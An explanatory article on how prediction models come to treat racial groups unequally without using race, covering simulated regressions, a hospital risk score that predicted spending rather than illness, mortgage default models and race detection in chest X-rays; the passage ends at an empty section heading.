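# How AI decisions come to treat social groups unequally without being trained to discriminate

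## What it means to say an algorithm does not care about social groups

Algorithmic bias occurs when an automated system gives systematically worse results to some groups of people than to others. Hospitals, banks, employers and welfare offices use software that learns from past records to predict who will fall ill, repay a loan, do a job well or commit fraud. This software has often been less accurate, or less favorable, for people of a particular race, sex, age or nationality, though usually nobody had designed it to treat them differently.

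How this happens is disputed. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) argues that an algorithm is only as good as its data, and that imperfect data pass on the prejudices of earlier decision-makers and older patterns of exclusion. The opposing view is that an algorithm uses race only if race improves its predictions, and that with informative enough inputs it will even correct for the prejudice in its data. Each view is right about some data, and to tell which one applies, we need to look at what a model does when it learns.

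### How a model learns from records

Suppose a college wants to estimate the grades that applicants would earn in their first year. It holds records of earlier students: their scores on two entrance tests, and the grades they went on to get. The recorded grade is the *label*, the outcome that the model is to predict. A linear regression, about the simplest model for the job, multiplies each score by a weight and adds a constant:

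$$\hat{y} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the scores and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted grade. Training the model means finding the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors over the old records, $\sum (y - \hat{y})^2$. This sum is called the *objective*. A large neural network has billions of weights and often uses a different measure of error, but its training is the same kind of search.

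In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues distinguish the *trainer*, the procedure that searches for the weights, from the *screener*, the finished formula that scores applicants. They think the danger comes mostly from the people who choose the label, inputs and records that the trainer uses.

If the college adds race to the inputs, as a column with 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else, the regression treats it like any other column of numbers. Race is a *protected attribute*, a personal characteristic (like sex, age or religion) that law or ethics restricts as a basis for decisions. The college can delete the column, which leaves it with a *group-blind* model, but other columns may carry much the same information. In a segregated city, for example, a postcode is a fair guide to race. Statisticians use the term *redundant encoding*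 when the remaining inputs allow someone to recover the deleted attribute. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, built a test for this that measures how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute.

A postcode that stands in for race is a *proxy*. In an older usage, the word means a variable that stands in for a desired outcome that is hard to observe. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) illustrates this usage with Griggs v. Duke Power, an early American discrimination case. The company required a high-school diploma for its better positions, as a sign of future competence. The diploma was a bad proxy because it had little to do with competence in those jobs, and the requirement shut out Black employees.

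### Discrimination in law

*Disparate treatment*, one of two kinds of discrimination recognised in American law, means deciding differently because of a person's group. Europeans call it direct discrimination. It is banned even when the statistics behind the decision are sound. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an employer with convincing evidence that women leave the workforce more often than men still may not mark women down for it. When a rule looks neutral, a court has to ask whether the employer adopted it because of its effect on the group or in spite of that effect.

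A neutral rule has a *disparate impact* when it disadvantages one group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. The related European term is indirect discrimination. A minimum running speed for police recruits, for example, could have a disparate impact. The police department has to show that the job requires that speed, or drop the rule.

US agencies have recently been giving up on this second kind. In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, said it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. The FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* says one reason is that such claims push businesses into racial balancing, and it cites Justice Thomas's view that racial imbalances can have innocent causes. The doctrine is still part of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, as American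 Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* notes.

In *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, Cofone describes the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact as a paradox, because anyone building a model must ignore the protected attribute to avoid the first and consider it to avoid the second.

### Three senses of "indifferent"

If "the algorithm does not care about race" is a statement about motive, it is almost trivially true. The algorithm's objective counts only errors, so it has no term for liking or disliking anyone. Kleinberg and colleagues write that an algorithm "has no intrinsic preference for discrimination, and no ulterior motives".

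Saying that an algorithm does not care about social groups can mean that it has no motive to treat them differently. It can also mean that the finished model gives group membership no weight, directly or through proxies, or that the groups end up with the same average prediction or the same chance of admission. People treat the first claim as if it implied the others without noticing, but a model with no motive may still rely heavily on race, and a model that ignores race may still reject most of one group.

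The strongest version of the indifference claim is that a learner gives weight to race only if, and only as far as, doing so reduces its error. If that is true, the learner has no discriminatory motive, but whether it uses race depends on the data, and equal outcomes are not guaranteed. Kleinberg and colleagues expect benefits from algorithms on the condition that people get the objective and the data right.

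### The claim on simulated students

With invented data, we can check a regression's results against a known truth. In this example, there are 1,000 imaginary students, a quarter of whom belong to a racial minority. Each has two test scores on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1. The formula for the first-year grade does not include race and is 0.368 times the first score plus 0.287 times the second, plus random noise.

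A regression that includes race as an input recovers roughly the right weights for the tests and gives race a weight of 0.011. With 1,000 students, chance alone will move that weight by about 0.07 in either direction, so 0.011 is indistinguishable from zero. Training could have given race a larger weight but did not, because using race would not have reduced the error.

The next simulation lowers both scores of every minority student by half a point, as worse schooling might, and generates grades from the scores as before. Race still gets almost no weight (0.030), but the average prediction for minority students is now lower by about 0.5 × (0.368 + 0.287), or 0.33. The simulated grades differ by about as much, averaging −0.30 for minority students and −0.01 for the rest. The model therefore has a disparate impact even though it makes almost no use of race and describes the simulated world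 correctly. Closing the gap in the predictions would mean adding about 0.3 to every minority student's forecast and accepting a larger error.

In the third of these worlds, the tests themselves are unfair. A student's ability $a$ determines the grade, apart from noise. Each test measures half of $a$ plus its own noise, then takes half a point off every minority student's score. Ability and grades do not differ between the groups. The regression gives the two tests weights of 0.345 and 0.335, and race a weight of 0.318 in the minority's favour.

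That last number is no accident, and a few lines of algebra produce it. Write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the recorded scores and $r$ for race (1 or 0). Adding back the missing half points gives

$$s_1 + s_2 + r = a + \text{noise},$$

where the noise from the two tests has a variance of 2 and ability has a variance of 1. The best guess of $a$ is therefore a third of the total:

$$\hat{y} = \tfrac{1}{3}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}s_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}r.$$

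Minimizing the error gives a bonus of one third, exactly enough to cancel the unfairness of the tests.

Without the race column, the model can no longer make this correction. The weights on the tests fall to 0.299 and 0.309, and the average prediction for the minority is about 0.30 lower than for everyone else, although the two groups earn the same grades. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point with letters of recommendation. If teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils, only a model with access to race can learn that these pupils do better in college than their letters suggest. The group-blind model is the unfair one here, and the model with access to race corrects the unfairness by treating applicants of different races differently.

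| Simulated world | Weight on test 1 | Weight on test 2 | Weight on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race has no bearing on anything | 0.367 | 0.329 | 0.011 |
| Minority scores lower, grades follow scores | 0.369 | 0.292 | 0.030 |
| Tests understate the minority | 0.345 | 0.335 | 0.318 |
| Tests understate the minority, race deleted | 0.299 | 0.309 | none |
| Tests overstate the minority | 0.326 | 0.344 | −0.306 |
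| Tests are fair, minority earns 0.33 more than its scores predict | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.325 |

The same pattern appears with redundant encoding, when three yes-or-no facts replace the race column. Each fact is true of a little under half the minority and a tenth of everyone else, so together they carry some information about a student's race. When the tests are fair, the regression still gives these facts almost no weight (0.044, −0.016 and −0.024). When the tests are unfair, the weights rise to 0.144, 0.082 and 0.116, and the model partly corrects for the unfairness by using the facts as a proxy for race.

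The last row of the table describes a world with fair tests, in which the minority does better than its scores predict. Its weights are practically the same as those of the world with unfair tests. The two worlds are algebraically the same, since moving a third of a point from one side of the equation to the other changes nothing. A weight on race therefore measures the gap between what the inputs predict and what happened, but does not show whether that gap comes from the test, the students' circumstances or something nobody recorded.

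### When race is useful without mattering

So far, the algorithm has given race a weight only where a test was unfair or a group's performance differed from what its scores suggested. It can also give race a weight when every test is fair and race has no effect on grades, if the tests are imprecise and the groups have different averages.

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, proved this for linear regression under conditions that could hardly be kinder: correct labels, unlimited data, one true formula for everybody, and the same amount of measurement noise for every person. With a single input, the weight that the regression gives to group membership is

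$$w_{\text{group}} = \frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_z^2 + \sigma_u^2}\,\beta\,\Delta\mu$$

In this formula, $\sigma_u^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of true ability within a group, $\beta$ is the true effect of ability on the outcome, and $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the groups' average abilities. If noise and ability have equal variance, $\beta$ is 1, and one group's average ability is one point lower because of poorer schools, the weight is −0.5. Of two students with identical ability, the one from the lower-scoring group then gets a forecast half a point lower.

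A noisy score is partly luck, so the best guess pulls it towards an average. If the model is given the student's group, it pulls the score towards that group's average. A group-blind model pulls every score towards the common average. It treats equally able students alike, but it underestimates the higher-scoring group as a whole and overestimates the lower-scoring one. Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, on crime rates, law students' grades and school pupils' grades. The weight on group membership grew with the noise where the groups had different averages, but not for male and female law students, whose averages were close.

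Leaving out an input has the same effect as measuring it with infinite noise. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, imagine a college where fewer applicants from poor schools write strong essays, and which stops reading essays to keep its ranking simple. An applicant's school then helps predict the quality of their unread essay, so a ranking that aims only at accuracy should count a poor school against them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove this for a broad class of simplified scores, in a setting where true merit does not depend on group. They see a parallel in human decisions, from a field experiment on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks widened after the laws took effect, and one explanation is that employers used race to guess the missing answer.

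These examples don't contradict the indifference claim as worded, because in each one group membership does reduce the error. But they make the claim much less reassuring, since a learner with no motive, perfect labels and unlimited data can still mark down a capable student because of the student's group.

### What the argument takes for granted

The simulation of students relies on four assumptions that may not hold for people in real records: the label is correct, there is enough data on every group, the objective matches what people want, and the learner has no history. The cases that follow test these assumptions.

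In the simulation, the label was the grade that the college wanted to predict. The regression could correct for the unfair tests only because the students' true grades revealed the bias. If the teachers who set the grades had taken off the same half point, the regression would have reproduced the prejudice, and its predictions would have appeared accurate. Outside a simulation, the label is often a proxy for the outcome, chosen because someone happened to record it.

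Even so, prejudiced record-keepers do not always produce a prejudiced model. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) analyses police officers who search a pedestrian when the chance of finding contraband seems high enough, and who set a lower bar for Black pedestrians. The officers act partly on behaviour that never enters the records. The White pedestrians they search therefore tend to have looked suspicious, while the Black pedestrians they search include many who did not, so searches of Black pedestrians find contraband less often. A model trained on the results of those searches will give Black pedestrians lower risk scores the more biased the officers were. The paper calls this bias reversal.

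This reversal disappears if the label changes slightly. A model trained to predict whether an officer would search someone inherits the officers' bias, and so does a model trained on data that counts everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. Rambachan and Roth found both the reversal and the inherited bias when they varied the degree of bias in training sets built from New York's stop-and-frisk records. The reversal also depends on officers reporting honestly what they find. "Bias in, bias out" is therefore too simple a rule, but it is also too simple to assume that training will remove whatever bias the data contains.

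The label also matters in a current dispute over AI regulation, because an output can match its label and still be false about the person if the label was wrong. In December 2025 President Trump told the FTC to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models", and the FTC has since proposed a policy under which federal law would override such state laws where the two conflict.

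The second assumption is that the data include enough people from the minority. A quarter of the simulated students belonged to it, which is plenty for estimating one weight. With only a handful, the estimated weight on race could take almost any value. Defenders of the indifference claim are right that, for a single weight in a well-specified regression, such errors will favour a small group as often as they hurt it, and that more data will correct them. This is less reassuring where any large error does harm, or where the inputs relate to the outcome differently in different groups. If 95 records in 100 come from one group, a change to the model that slightly improves each of their predictions can reduce the total error even if it worsens each of the other five predictions by eighteen times as much. The model then fits the majority, and more data in the same proportions will not help.

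When the objective is squared error, an overestimate counts the same as an underestimate of the same size, and everyone's errors are added into one total. A welfare office may think it far worse to accuse an honest claimant than to miss a dishonest one. It may also want these mistakes to fall evenly across groups, though "evenly" has several meanings that can conflict. These preferences affect the search for weights only if someone writes them into the objective. Software that plans actions, such as the path of a car, likewise minimises whatever total its designers gave it, even if that total is small because one person carries most of the risk.

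Finally, the regression's weights depended only on the 1,000 records, since least squares arrives at the same weights wherever the search begins. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing, in *pre-training*, and then goes through *post-training*, which shapes how it answers. When an employer asks it to rank job applicants, it may never have seen any records of how that employer's past hires turned out. In that case, there was no training error on the hiring task that using race could reduce, so we can't use the indifference claim to predict how much weight the model will give to an applicant's name. That weight depends on associations the model learned earlier, while its training was reducing error on something else.

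## A hospital risk score that predicted spending instead of illness

The imaginary college had a record of the grades it wanted to predict, but a hospital that wants to know which patients will need the most care next year has no equivalent record. Someone has to decide whether to measure need by diagnoses, test results or bills. The companies that sell risk scores to American hospitals mostly chose to measure it by bills.

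In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the effects of predicting spending instead of illness in one widely used score. Outside researchers can usually see only a commercial algorithm's results. This team also had its inputs, its objective and the patients' later medical records, so they could trace a disparity to its source.

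### What the score was for

Many hospitals run care management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to give places to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Software ranks patients by predicted need. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States every year.

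The score in the study came from software called Impact Pro, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. Optum, which sells the software, is owned by UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest American health insurer. The software was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims data. The data include age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

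### Equal scores, unequal illness

The main sample consisted of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. All were insured and in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Many appear in more than one year, so there are 11,929 yearly records for Black patients and 88,080 for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues asked whether the score was *calibrated*, meaning that a given score goes with the same average outcome in both groups. With $R$ for the score and $Y$ for the outcome, the condition is

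$$E[Y \mid R, \text{White}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}]$$

The answer depends on the outcome used for $Y$. If $Y$ is next year's cost, the score comes close to passing. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and in the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. If $Y$ is the number of active chronic conditions, the score fails. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the score would have passed a check against cost alone.

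Both results can hold because less was spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. The gap was $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport or time off work to get care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of doctors and to doctors' own prejudices. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

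On average, Black patients had slightly higher scores than White patients (the 52nd percentile against the 50th) and 12% higher costs ($8,442 against $7,540). But they also had 58% more active conditions (1.90 each against 1.20), and the score followed spending rather than illness.

Adding race to the inputs would have done little about this. Race could correct for the unfair tests in the simulation because the label there was sound. Here the label was cost, and cost data alone can't show that cost is the wrong thing to predict. The costs of Black and White patients with the same score differed by only about $150 at the median, so race would have added little to a prediction of cost.

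### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose Ruth and Diane both have diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease, and need the same amount of care. Ruth lives near a teaching hospital and saw her specialists all year, and her care cost $12,000. Diane has no car and can't easily leave work, so she skipped most of her appointments, and her care cost $7,000. Each woman's care will cost the same again next year. The hospital's programme takes patients whose predicted cost is above $10,000.

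A crude model that uses only the diagnoses predicts $9,500 for each woman, which is wrong by $2,500 in each case but treats them alike. A better model also uses last year's spending. It correctly predicts $12,000 for Ruth and $7,000 for Diane, so Ruth gets a nurse and Diane does not. A million more patient records or a more powerful algorithm would not change these predictions, because they are already correct for spending, the label the developers chose. If the label were the number of chronic conditions, the correct prediction would be three for each woman.

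In this example, the extra input made the model better at predicting cost but worse at identifying patients who needed care. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, found the same thing in a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. They trained two models to predict future cost, one on all 150 available inputs and the other on 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, selecting patients with the smaller model would have enrolled more Black patients and more high-need patients, defined as those with at least three chronic diseases the following year.

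Their paper also gives a condition under which leaving out an input must help. Write $Y$ for the true outcome, $Y'$ for the proxy that serves as the label, $X$ for the inputs already in the model and $Z$ for one more. If the model's prediction is linear in $Z$, dropping $Z$ reduces the mean squared error on $Y$ whenever

$$E[\text{Cov}(Y, Z \mid X)] \quad \text{and} \quad E[\text{Cov}(Y', Z \mid X)]$$

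have opposite signs. Their main illustration comes from policing, where courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer offences, because it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is still likelier to be arrested again. Knowing the neighbourhood improves a forecast of arrests and can spoil a forecast of crime. If the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise, none of this happens, and extra inputs help as usual.

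### Choosing the label

Cost, like the diploma in Griggs, is a proxy for the outcome rather than for race. Someone picks such a proxy before training begins, in a step data scientists call *problem formulation*, which turns a vague aim ("find the patients who need help") into a column of a dataset. Obermeyer explained in written testimony for a 2024 Senate Finance Committee hearing, published in *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), that "there is no variable available called 'future health needs'". When the chosen column differs systematically from the outcome people care about, researchers call this *label bias*.

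To see how much the choice of label matters, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. They used the same training method, left out race, and changed only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients |
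|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting its own label, but all three can predict the others to some extent, and a developer could have defended choosing any of them. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

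The study's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the Black share of patients above the original score's 97th percentile, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier White patients in this group with sicker Black patients from below the cutoff until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation uses illnesses that could not be known in advance, and it never brings in a sick White patient from below the cutoff. It shows how large the gap in health was. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents 46.5% as the result of changing the label, but the model that Obermeyer and colleagues trained on chronic conditions produced a share of 26.7%.

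### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth replied that the study had found its model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That is true, and for some purposes cost is the right label. An insurer that sets premiums or reserves money for next year's claims needs to know what its members will cost, even when the reasons for those costs are unjust. The same company may use algorithms both to predict costs and to manage care. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an insurer that uses them in "almost every aspect" of its business, including case management and actuarial work.

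Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice to predict cost reasonable, even for care management. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the hospital had contracts that made it bear some of the financial risk of its patients' care. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used scores by how well they predicted cost.

But total cost is a poor guide even to savings. Care management saves money by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. An insurer interested only in money should therefore choose the patients with the highest avoidable costs. The model trained on total cost identified 18.7% of these patients, and the model trained on chronic conditions identified 18.2%. An insurer that switched to the second model would have found almost as many of them, and a model trained on avoidable cost would have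 found more than either.

Optum's second defence, as Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, was that the cost model was only one of many things hospitals should consider, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. In the study, however, doctors corrected the score very little, if at all. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, the figure would have been 29.2%.

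Counting chronic conditions also has problems. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count can understate her need for much the same reason that her bills do. The sickest patients are also not necessarily the ones a nurse can help most. To find the patients who would benefit most, a hospital would have to estimate how each patient would fare with and without the programme, which is much harder than predicting who will be ill.

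### What happened to the score

Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

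Obermeyer told the senators in February 2024 that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was selling the improved model or the old one. He believed cost-predicting scores were still in use, and said none of the companies behind them had publicly disavowed them. Some other vendors responded to the problem. Milliman (2020), an actuarial firm, examined its own risk models for the same bias. Arcadia, a health data company, advertises a score that combines total cost with avoidable emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions.

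At the hearing, Obermeyer asked Congress to make developers state exactly what their algorithms predict, so that nobody could sell a cost forecast as a measure of "risk" or "need". He also asked for independent tests of accuracy, overall and for each protected group. A company could comply with both requirements without revealing how its model works.

### Testing labels before use

Recent research tries to detect bad labels before a model is used on patients. AEquity, a method from 2025, compares candidate labels on a small sample. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, its developers tested it on the hospital case with 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and report that this was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels. A hospital could afford to collect better measurements of health for a sample of that size.

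Often no better label is available. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) proposes keeping the flawed label and restricting the inputs to criteria that experts have tied to the real outcome. The reasoning, close to that of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, is that a model can't use misleading details that are left out of its inputs.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for whether a model predicts something it should not. The user lists acceptable stand-ins for the true outcome and one unacceptable target, such as race or a different illness. The model is recalibrated for each outcome, and it passes only if the data show that its error is then smaller on every acceptable stand-in than on the unacceptable target. In an example from university admissions, a model passed when the unacceptable target was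 gender but did not pass when it was race. A hospital could use the test to check whether a score predicts serious illness better than high spending, but someone there would first have to suspect that the score was predicting spending.

### The law on health algorithms

New York's regulators wrote to UnitedHealth within days of the study. According to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*, they said the results, "whether intentional or not, are unacceptable and are unlawful in New York", and told the company to stop using the program unless it could show that the program did not discriminate. By contrast, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says the score had broken no regulator's rule.

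The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) addressed such tools in its 2024 rule against discrimination in health care, in a section on "patient care decision support tools" (Federal Register, 2024). Hospitals and other providers that receive federal money had until May 2025 to comply, though the American College of Radiology warned that a reorganisation at HHS had left its plans for enforcement unclear. The rule does not apply to administrative or billing tools, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A cost forecast might therefore be exempt when used for billing but covered when a hospital uses it to choose patients for extra care. A June 2026 notice confirmed that the rule remains in force, apart from some provisions on sex discrimination that a court had struck down (Federal Register, 2026).

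HHS's 2026 rule on Title VI, the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes, eliminates disparate impact as a way of establishing discrimination, as KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains. Disparate impact is broader than disparate treatment and fits this case best. A claim of disparate treatment would have little support, because the hospital score had no race input and Obermeyer and colleagues describe its bias as inadvertent.

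## Hiding race from a model: lending decisions and chest X-rays

The hospital score had no race input. American lenders also leave race out of their models, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids them to refuse credit or set its terms based on race. The other inputs can still contain traces of race, which is called redundant encoding. Research on mortgages and chest X-rays has tried to measure how much this matters in practice.

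### Predicting who will default on a mortgage

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) asked in *Predictably Unequal?* what would happen if mortgage lenders replaced their traditional statistical models with machine learning. The traditional model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, as the college's regression did, and then converts the total into a probability. The main replacement was a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts borrowers by a series of questions, such as whether the credit score is below 680 and whether the loan covers more than 80% of the house's price. A forest can capture curved relationships and combinations of inputs that a weighted sum misses.

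Mortgages suit this question because American lenders must record the race of mortgage applicants but are not allowed to ask about it for most other loans. The researchers matched nearly 10 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013 with payment records and predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They fitted each model with and without race.

A more accurate model spreads its forecasts further apart, so some borrowers look safer than before and others look riskier. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than White and Asian borrowers to look safer. Fuster and colleagues then fed the forecasts into a simple model of a competitive market, in which lenders charge each borrower according to predicted risk. In this simulated market, slightly more people got loans under machine learning, and the gap in approvals between groups narrowed a little. Interest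 rates varied more, both between groups and within them.

There are two possible reasons for this. The forest may have found real relationships between finances and default that the older model was too rigid to fit, which the paper calls flexibility. Or it may have inferred borrowers' race from their finances and used it to predict default, which the paper calls triangulation. Both can produce the same forecasts, as a small invented example shows.

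Suppose a town has two groups of equal size with the same average income. In group A, 10% of people have low incomes, 80% have middle incomes and 10% have high incomes. In group B, the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. In one version of the town, 2% of group A and 6% of group B default, whatever their income. In the other version, the default rate depends only on income. It is 5.2% for people with low or high incomes (many of the high earners have unsteady businesses) and 2.8% for people with middle incomes.

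A straight-line model that sees only income finds no slope in either town and predicts 4% for everybody. A flexible model predicts the actual default rate at each income level. Where only group matters, four in five low earners belong to group B, so their default rate is

$$0.8 \times 6\% + 0.2 \times 2\% = 5.2\%,$$

and the same sum gives 5.2% for high earners and 2.8% for the middle. These are exactly the rates in the town where only income matters. In both towns the flexible model's average forecast is 3.28% for group A and 4.72% for group B, and no amount of staring at a group-blind model will tell anyone which town it came from.

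We can tell the two cases apart by giving both models the group. Where only group matters, the straight-line model now predicts 2% and 6% for the two groups, and the flexible model can't improve on it. Where only income matters, the flexible model still predicts better because it separates the middle earners from the rest.

Fuster and colleagues applied this reasoning to the real mortgages and found that most of the change came from flexibility. The forest predicted a borrower's race from the other inputs better than the logistic regression did, so those inputs did redundantly encode race. But adding race as an input to either model improved its forecasts of default only slightly, which means that reconstructing race from the other inputs could do little to improve them.

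This is good evidence for the indifference claim. Race did little to improve the models' predictions and the models made little use of it, but the gap in interest rates still widened. Hiding race more thoroughly would have changed almost nothing. The study has the usual weakness of loan data, which is that nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. It also simulates a market and does not observe what lenders charged after adopting such models.

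### Race in a chest X-ray

A lender can at least list its model's inputs and debate whether to use each one. A medical imaging model takes in a grid of pixels, and radiologists do not expect to be able to tell a patient's race from them.

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of a group than to a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the maximum is 1. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, including images from hospitals that had supplied no training data. They scored 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

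The team then looked for an explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and disease patterns and breast density each did so with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race after the researchers cropped the images, added noise or filtered out so much detail that a person could make out very little. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, Lotter (2024) provided part of the explanation by showing that the way technicians take and process an image affects what a network predicts about race, partly because the hospitals' datasets contain images that were taken and processed differently for different racial groups.

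In a 2022 study, Gichoya and colleagues successfully trained networks to identify patients' race from chest X-rays. The images therefore contain information about race, but a network trained to detect pneumonia might never learn to extract that information, or might extract it without using it.

Researchers look inside a disease model with a *probe*. They freeze the trained network, take the list of numbers that its last internal layer computes for each image, and train a small classifier to predict race from those numbers. If the probe succeeds, someone can read race out of the model. Whether the model uses it is a further question. Imagine a last layer with only two numbers, $h_1$ for the size of the heart's shadow and $h_2$ for some texture that differs by race, and a disease score of

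$$\text{score} = w_1 h_1 + w_2 h_2.$$

A probe can recover race from $h_2$ whatever the weights are, even if $w_2$ is zero and changing the texture never changes the diagnosis. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that the same holds for real networks, where retraining part of a disease model to predict race cannot by itself establish that the model relies on race. They also found that some of the difference in error rates between groups disappeared when they resampled the test images to correct for differences in the patients' characteristics and in how common each disease was.

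Showing that a model uses the information requires evidence that its answers depend on it. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to providing that evidence. The researchers looked for shortcuts, which are features that predict a disease in the training data without being signs of it. For example, if most elderly patients at a hospital have enlarged hearts, a network can lower its error by detecting old age. It will then do badly on healthy old people and sick young ones.

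Yang and colleagues trained a large number of disease models and measured how well a probe could recover age, sex or race from each one, and how much its error rates differed between groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps. This correlation alone doesn't show that the models used the information, since a hard dataset could cause both. But the researchers also tried training methods that strip out demographic information or stop the largest group from dominating the error. On new images from the original source, these methods shrank the gaps with little loss of accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models do use demographic shortcuts. That seems right, but such methods change more in a network than how it encodes race, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to race alone.

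The correction was less reliable on X-rays from other hospitals, where the model that had been fairest on the original hospital's data was often no longer the fairest. The models that encoded the least demographic information tended to be the fairest there. That makes sense if the unfairness comes from a shortcut, because a link between age and heart disease in one hospital's records may not hold in another's.

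More recent work has extended both findings. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models that learn from X-rays paired with written reports. The models missed disease in marginalised groups more often than board-certified radiologists did, especially in Black women. They also encoded a lot of demographic information internally, but the study did not test whether this was linked to the missed diagnoses. *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (2025) reports an AUC of about 0.7 for predicting a patient's type of insurance from X-rays with no visible disease. The signal persisted when the networks were trained on patients of a single race, so removing race from the images would still leave a rough indicator of who is poor.

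Earlier research had found that X-ray models wrongly labeled some groups of patients as healthy more often than others. Lotter reduced this bias by adjusting for equipment-related differences between images, without using anyone's race.

### When an input counts as a proxy

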